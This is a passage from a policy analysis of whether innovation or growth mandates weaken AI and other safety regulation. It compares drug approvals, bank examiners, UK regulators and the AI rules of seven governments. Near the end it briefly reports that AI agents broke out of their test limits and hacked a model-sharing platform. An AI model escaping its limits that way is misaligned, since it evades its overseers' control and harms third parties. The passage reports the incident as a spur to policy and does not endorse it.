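In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2020), Cohen, Gurun and Li found that regulators in the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea make 18.6% of their drug approvals in December, more than double the share in an average month. No law sets a December deadline. They think officials want to finish pending work before the new year.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of harmful side effects than comparable drugs in both America and Europe, though the American figure has borderline statistical significance. December drugs were no more novel than others, and companies didn't appear to have timed risky applications to arrive then. Cohen and colleagues estimated that hasty reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They counted the extra reports as real harm from the drugs, which is a big assumption because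 doctors and patients can report any reaction they suspect.

The result supports Carpenter's view that haste is dangerous, but it weakens the case for blaming political deadlines in particular, because regulators seem to rush without them. Officials could meet a deadline by quickly rejecting doubtful drugs, but they mostly don't. Cohen and colleagues suggest that approvals are a visible sign of productivity, while the harm from a bad one takes years to appear. This conflicts with the blame argument for innovation duties, which assumes that fear of criticism makes regulators refuse too much.

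Faster review can still do more good than harm. In a 2008 cost-benefit analysis of the user fee laws, Philipson, Berndt, Gottschalk and Sun estimated that quicker access to drugs had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 were lost to drugs that the FDA later withdrew. But the companies' fees also paid for more reviewers, and with the extra staff, the FDA might have kept most of the speed under a looser deadline. Carpenter recommended that Congress rely less on deadlines and more on hiring.

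An AI regulator with a 30-day limit would face the same problem more acutely. If testers found something worrying on day 28, the regulator would have to allow the model's release, refuse it or ask for more time. A law could let the regulator pause the deadline when it finds a serious danger, provided it says what the danger is. The FDA had a crude version of this by 2008, when its head of new drug reviews authorised managers to miss deadlines if necessary.

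### Examiners who inspect the same banks

Neither performance scores nor drug withdrawals show whether a regulator with competing aims applies a weaker standard to the same company. Banking allows a rare direct comparison. The British financial regulators' competitiveness objective is too recent to judge by bank failures, but American states have long had a similar interest in keeping local lending going.

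Many American banks have both a state and a federal regulator, which take turns examining them on a fixed schedule. Banks can't choose who examines them next, so differences between the regulators' ratings are unlikely to reflect differences between banks. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi compared the ratings that state and federal examiners gave the same banks under the same rules. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners, who then reversed some of the downgrades.

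The economists linked the gap partly to the greater weight state regulators gave to the local economy and to differences in resources. They found no sign that state examiners were lenient in the hope of a job in banking. Where state regulators were more lenient, more banks failed and fewer repaid government aid.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring stringency, and it suggests that concern for growth can soften a regulator's judgement without any change to the written rules. It doesn't show what a statutory growth duty would do, because the states' concern came from their position, not from a clause telling examiners to consider growth. A tougher rating also isn't necessarily a better one. If a federal examiner marks down a sound bank, a small town may lose its main source of loans, and counts of bank failures don't include that loss.

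## Whether innovation mandates predict weaker AI safety rules

The study of bank examiners could isolate leniency because state and federal regulators judged the same banks under the same rules. AI does not yet have a case where two regulators do this. To test whether innovation mandates lead to weaker safety rules, a researcher has to compare countries that differ in many other ways, or compare one regulator with its own past.

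Either comparison needs a measure of how strongly a mandate favours innovation and a separate measure of stringency, meaning how much the rules demand, how firmly they bind and how soon they apply. Classifying Japan's mandate as favouring innovation because Japan's rules are weak would assume the link that the comparison is meant to test.

### Two simple scales

A scale for the mandate can run from 0 to 4:

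| Score | Place of innovation, growth or competitiveness in the mandate |
|---|---|
| 0 | Absent, or the regulator may not consider it |
| 1 | The regulator must consider it, or the law gives it weaker wording than safety |
| 2 | The regulator must pursue it as far as safety allows |
| 3 | It stands beside safety with no ranking |
| 4 | It is the main aim |

Stringency has three parts, each worth 0 to 2 points, for a total of up to 6:

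| Part | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Nothing specific | Companies must publish their own promises and keep them | Companies must meet requirements that the law or a regulator sets |
| Force | No penalty | Modest fixed fines | Fines tied to turnover, or loss of the right to offer the service |
| Timing | Not in force | In force, with penalties on hold | In force, with penalties |

A voluntary scheme scores 0 on all three parts because a company can simply decline.

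The scores below cover rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. All seven governments have had to decide what to do about these models, whereas rules on particular uses, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, are spread across dozens of laws.

| Place | Innovation score | Reason for the innovation score | Demand | Force | Timing | Stringency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 1 | "Ensuring" protection, "supporting" innovation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
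| UK | 1 | Have-regard duty for most regulators | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| US federal government | 4 | President's order makes AI dominance the aim | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| California | 3 | Findings cover both, unranked | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Japan | 4 | Law exists to promote AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| South Korea | 3 | Rights and competitiveness, unranked | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| China | 3 | Equal emphasis | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

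Some of these scores are debatable. Trump's June 2026 order puts innovation and security side by side, which could justify a 3 for the US federal government. South Korea's ministry can fine a company and also order it to stop, which could justify a 2 for force. The EU would look weaker if judged on hiring software, because lawmakers have postponed the rules for it until December 2027.

### Which places fit the prediction

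If innovation mandates lead to weak rules, places with high innovation scores should have low stringency scores. Japan and the US federal government fit this pattern, with the highest innovation scores and no binding duties on model developers. The EU also fits, with a low innovation score and a high stringency score. California and South Korea are at or near the middle of both scales. The UK and China don't fit the pattern.

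A correlation coefficient measures the overall pattern. It runs from −1, where stringency falls in a straight line as the innovation score rises, to 1, where the two rise together. The coefficient for all seven places is −0.30, which is in the predicted direction but weak. Two unrelated scales would produce a figure at least that far from zero about half the time. It also changes a great deal with small changes to the data:

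| Change to the data | Correlation |
|---|---|
| None | −0.30 |
| Leave out the EU | 0.00 |
| Leave out the UK | −0.80 |
| Leave out China | −0.40 |
| Score China's rules 0 | −0.41 |
| Score the UK's mandate 4 | −0.83 |
| Score the UK's mandate 0 | −0.14 |

The last two rows show the effect of scoring the UK by what ministers say instead of by statute. The US score already works this way, because Congress has given no regulator a mandate for general-purpose AI. In January 2025 British ministers told regulators that growth was the government's absolute top priority, which would score 4. In a letter of September 2026 to the chair of the Commons business committee, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote that "our overriding priority is the safety and security of the British people", which would score 0. Although the Growth Duty didn't change between the two statements, the correlation would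 be statistically significant with the first score and close to zero with the second.

The UK's stringency score is also harsh. Ritchie and colleagues describe British policy as less cautious than the EU's but more willing to address risks than America's, and the government has built a respected testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's tests don't count towards the score because companies don't have to cooperate, and the score measures what the rules require rather than how safe people are. But these voluntary tests may well prevent more harm than a South Korean fine of at most $20,000.

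China is the more important exception. It gives development and security equal emphasis, yet companies must have a regulator's acceptance before they launch a public chatbot, which neither the EU nor California requires. A government can therefore name innovation as an equal aim and still write some of the world's strictest rules.

China would fit the prediction better if the scale counted only protection against hacking, weapons or accidents, because its score would be much lower. The test questions in the Chinese rules mostly concern forbidden content, and the government has its own reasons to control speech, whatever it wants from the AI industry. But even setting China's score to 0, an extreme assumption, moves the correlation only to −0.41, because the UK still doesn't fit.

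China's final 2023 rules had softer duties than the draft and new language on innovation. These changes fit the prediction better than China's position in the table does, but pressure from companies and a weak economy probably explain both.

The comparison between California and the US federal government is more useful because both cover the same companies and many of the same models. Their innovation scores differ by one point and their stringency scores by four. But Congress's inaction gave California's legislature a reason to act, and different parties run the two governments. The one-point difference in innovation scores is probably too small to explain the gap in stringency.

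### The British financial regulators before and after 2023

Comparing a regulator with its own past controls for many differences between countries. The FCA and the PRA moved from 1 to 2 on the innovation scale in August 2023, when their secondary objective on growth took effect. Before that, growth was only one of several principles they had to take into account.

In January 2026 MPs on the Treasury Committee criticised how the two regulators and the Treasury were dealing with AI. *Regulators and govt are 'not doing enough' to manage AI risks* (Sagar, 2026) reports the committee's finding that 75% of British financial companies now use AI. The MPs wrote that the authorities' "wait-and-see approach" was exposing consumers and the financial system to "potentially serious harm". They worried about lenders and insurers making decisions nobody could explain, chatbots giving bad financial advice,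 and automated traders all selling at once. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, wasn't confident that the financial system could cope with a major AI incident.

The committee made three main recommendations:

- The FCA should publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how its consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on what it expects of senior managers.
- The Bank of England, which includes the PRA, and the FCA should run stress tests designed for AI.
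- The Treasury should designate the major AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, which would let the financial regulators oversee them directly.

Parliament published the replies on 16 April (UK Parliament, *AI in financial services*, 2025). All three authorities rejected the "wait and see" label and argued that existing rules already cover AI (Financial Institutions News, *Regulators reject Treasury Committee's claims on wait and see approach*, 2026). The Treasury expected to make its first decisions on critical third parties during 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). The FCA pointed to its testing services and to two general rules: the Consumer Duty, which requires companies to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers, and a rule that makes named senior managers personally accountable.

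The Bank's reply has the most detail about dates. In Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter from the deputy governor for financial stability, most of the approach turns out to predate the growth objective:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Bank and the FCA publish a discussion paper on how existing rules apply to AI |
| May 2023 | The PRA issues principles for managing the risks of banks' models, which apply to any technology but deliberately cover AI |
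| August 2023 | The growth and competitiveness objective takes effect |
| 2024 | The FCA explains how its general rules apply to AI |
| May 2025 | The Bank and the FCA set up a consortium with industry to study AI's risks |
| January 2026 | The PRA names AI among its priorities for supervising banks |

The regulators applied general rules to AI before 2023 and still do, so the objective can't have caused that approach. Breeden did cite the objective in her letter, writing that the Bank wants responsible adoption of AI to contribute to "competition, competitiveness, and growth". But many respondents to the 2022 paper had already said they saw no regulatory barriers to safe adoption, so there was little for a growth objective to remove.

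The growth objective could still have stopped the regulators from becoming stricter. ChatGPT appeared a month after the 2022 discussion paper, and AI use in finance has spread widely since. A regulator without a growth objective might have responded with new rules, and keeping the old approach in a riskier market could amount to weaker regulation. The letters can't settle this, because nobody records the rules that officials considered and dropped.

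Two facts make this explanation less likely. First, the FCA tightened its general protection of consumers through the Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023, a month before the growth objective, although it had planned the duty well beforehand. Second, companies told the committee's MPs that the FCA's approach was reactive and gave them "little practical clarity" about how to use AI lawfully. Clearer guidance would help companies adopt AI as well as protect their customers, so an official trying to serve the growth objective should have wanted to write it.

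Waiting may also have been sensible in parts of the financial system. In April 2026 the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the whole system, judged that companies hadn't yet adopted the most advanced AI in ways that would endanger it. The committee also expected the risks to rise, "potentially rapidly". Breeden agreed that stress tests are useful and promised to include AI in scenario analysis and cyber tests, but she didn't commit to the separate AI stress test the MPs wanted. A regulator concerned only with safety could have reached the same conclusion in April 2026, even if it proved wrong within months.

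### Ofcom and the data protection regulator

The communications regulator Ofcom gained the Growth Duty in May 2024, and its rules then became much stricter, which at first looks like strong evidence against the prediction. The Online Safety Act, which Parliament had passed in October 2023, began to bind platforms on illegal content in March 2025 and on children's protection that July. Ofcom has since fined companies for breaking it, including the message board 4chan. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X after people used the platform's AI chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of real people. The government has also announced that it will bring AI chatbots within the Act's scope, according to Regulation Tomorrow's account of the FCA's reply.

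Parliament made the rules stricter, however, and would probably have done so under any growth duty. Ofcom's online safety work can't be compared with its own past record because it had hardly any such powers before. That work also appears to fall outside the Growth Duty, as Bates Wells noted. If so, the duty could affect it only indirectly, through the attitudes of staff and managers.

The Growth Duty covers Ofcom's telecoms work but not its online safety work, so a researcher could compare the two. If the duty softens decisions, Ofcom should have become more lenient in telecoms than in online safety. Someone could test this by counting investigations, fines and average delays in each area from 2022 to 2026. But the two areas involve different companies and harms, and online safety regulation was new, so differences in the figures might not be due to the duty.

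The evidence so far is thin. In February 2026, Figueiredo reported in *UK tech regulators strained by growth agenda ahead of shouldering more duties* that Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had yet to show that the growth agenda suited them. Companies were struggling to work out how it would affect enforcement. They would presumably have noticed if the regulators had openly gone easy on them because of growth.

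The Information Commissioner's case is harder to interpret, because Parliament changed the duty and the underlying law at the same time. Since August 2025 the Commissioner has had to consider innovation. The Act that added this duty also loosened the rules on automated decisions, so companies may now let software make important decisions about people in more situations, provided they offer safeguards such as a human review. If the Commissioner brings fewer cases against hiring software in 2027, the most likely reason is that the law now allows more of it.

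The Commissioner was already cautious about punishing AI companies before the new duty. In 2017 the office found that a London hospital trust had broken the law by giving Google's DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients, but it didn't impose a fine. In 2023 it threatened action over Snapchat's chatbot, then closed the case in 2024 after the company did more work on the risks. The £7.5 million fine for Clearview AI in 2022 came almost two years after the investigation began, so fifteen months under the new duty is too short to show a change in enforcement. The Commissioner did open investigations into X and Grok's developer, xAI, in February 2026, so the duty hasn't stopped the office from investigating well-known AI companies.

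### The missing British law on frontier AI

Britain scores 0 for stringency mostly because it has no law requiring the developers of frontier AI, the most capable models, to make those models safe. Labour promised such requirements in the King's Speech of July 2024. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, the Labour peer Lord Watson of Invergowrie asked why his own government had dropped the promise in favour of weaker rules on how people use AI (Hansard, 2026).

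*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes the gap. The government can't stop a model's release or require pre-release access, independent checks of a company's safety claims, evidence that the model is safe, or incident reports. Companies face too few controls on using models internally before launch and on publishing "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and nobody can recall. There is also too little redress for people who are harmed and too little protection for employees who raise the alarm.

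The remaining gap on the committee's list of ten is that nobody has defined which harms and risks are acceptable. The MPs want the government to decide this and answer to Parliament for it.

The committee presents its case as one for growth, citing estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. It argues that this will happen only if people trust the technology. The MPs could therefore use a growth mandate to argue for strict rules. The trust argument again applies better to hospitals and banks than to chatbots.

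#### Whether a regulator's mandate explains the gap

Britain's regulators can't have caused this gap by giving growth too much weight, because none has a mandate broad enough to fill it. Each covers only its own field, such as workplaces, finance or personal data. AISI tests the most advanced models but is part of government, not a regulator. The parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) notes that many regulators deal with some AI harms but no single body coordinates them, and criticises the law for not targeting those who create the systems.

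On 6 December 2026 the UK business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for an AI law and for compulsory testing before release. His main worry was a legal step that meant Britain "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He added that proposing rules with nobody to regulate would be as bad as having all the players and no rules. He also sees much of the AI race as a contest between the United States and China. He said it's "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*), and he prefers to rely on regulators in each sector (EconoTimes, 2026, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*).

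Reynolds is right that a British law can't control what an American or Chinese company builds at home. But it could control what the company sells in Britain, as the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied. The EU is the closest test of whether companies would leave. The main American chatbots stayed on sale there after its duties on model developers began in August 2025, although Meta had already withheld some models from Europe in 2024. Britain is a much smaller market, so a company would lose less by leaving it.

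In the Lords debate, Lord Black of Brentwood cited Google as proof that large technology companies don't flee from proportionate regulation. The day before, Google had announced that it would give publishers worldwide more control over its use of their work, after the Competition and Markets Authority imposed binding rules on its search business. Lord Black is deputy chairman of the Telegraph's publisher, which benefits from those rules. Google earns a lot of money from search in Britain, so a developer that expects little revenue there might decide differently.

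According to Constantin, who cites the *Guardian*, officials fear that a new regulator could end AISI's early access to American models. Lord Tarassenko told the Lords that in the spring of 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Claude Mythos Preview, a model with dangerous hacking skills. A law that ended this cooperation could make Britain less safe. But a company that would withdraw its models because of a law could also withdraw them for other reasons, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access.

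Reynolds weighed access to technology against safety, as an innovation mandate would require a regulator to do, but he did so without any mandate and before a regulator existed. Two of the peers' proposals would introduce mandates. Lord Harper, a Conservative, wanted a short law telling existing regulators to apply common principles on AI, balanced against their duties on growth and innovation. The weighting between the two would then start to matter, because those regulators would decide how strict to be. Lord Tarassenko wanted to make AISI an independent body by statute, so that a future minister couldn't close it or change its purpose overnight.

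Ministers haven't clearly decided to leave things as they are. Narayan's September letter kept "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

### Why the pattern could mislead

The most serious problem for any comparison is that the same people often write the mandate and the rules. President Trump, for example, cancelled the duty to report safety tests three days before he set the aim of American dominance in AI, so the aim didn't cause the cancellation. Both came from a president who wanted lighter rules. The same is probably true of Japan, where the government wanted a law that would encourage AI and wrote one without penalties.

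A bias can also run the other way. Legislators who want strict rules may add a line about innovation to win votes or calm companies, while legislators whose bills impose no requirements have no need to. California's SB 53 mentions innovation partly because the governor had vetoed its predecessor as a threat to innovation. Such additions would make strict laws look more friendly to innovation than they are, and could hide a real effect of mandates. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act is an exception, since it is strict but has no purpose clause.

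Seven cases are also far too few, since a researcher would need about 29 independent cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of −0.5, which would be a fairly strong effect. These seven aren't independent either. The same few American companies lobby most of these governments, and the governments watch one another's laws. The EU relaxed its timetable partly out of worry about American and Chinese competition. California is part of the United States, so counting them as separate cases is questionable.

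Incidents may affect policy more than any mandate does. The June 2026 US order came after Anthropic had warned about the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos, as Lord Taylor of Warwick told the Lords. The order moved a president who had campaigned for light regulation back towards testing. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of their test limits and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In a letter of 4 September, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were still enough. In October the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened a long-term inquiry after testimony from whistleblowers and resignations by safety experts, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

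The prime minister, Andy Burnham, then answered the committee chair's questions on 30 November (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He read out a letter that AISI had sent him a day earlier, warning that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. He called it the start of a new conversation about AI. Six days later Reynolds ruled out a law. The incidents had changed the government's tone and its agenda for international talks, but not its position on legislation, and no regulator's mandate had changed.

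Incidents also make before-and-after comparisons unreliable. Ofcom could become stricter with chatbots in 2027 because of a scandal about a particular chatbot, and the FCA could do so because of a wave of fraud. Any growth duty in force at the time would look harmless, even if it had made the regulator's response milder.

The comparison suggests that an innovation aim doesn't guarantee weak rules, since China gives development equal emphasis but also requires a test before release. A mandate that puts safety first doesn't guarantee strong rules either, since most of Britain's regulators have one but Britain has no rule for frontier models. The comparison can't show how much a given clause weakens a given rule, or whether it weakens it at all. Even Carrigan's study of 144 agencies couldn't rule out that governments combine tasks where the work is hardest.

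The planned Regulating for Growth Bill could allow a better test, because its stronger duty would cover only some of the regulators now under the Growth Duty. Before the Bill takes effect, a researcher could record how many safety requirements in each regulator's draft rules survive into the final version and how often the regulator takes action against companies. After a few years, the researcher could compare the changes at regulators under the new duty with the changes at the rest. Ministers will choose which regulators the new duty covers, probably those they think too cautious, so the two groups won't be identical. But both groups would face the same government, the same economy and many of the same AI scandals, unlike regulators in Britain and China.
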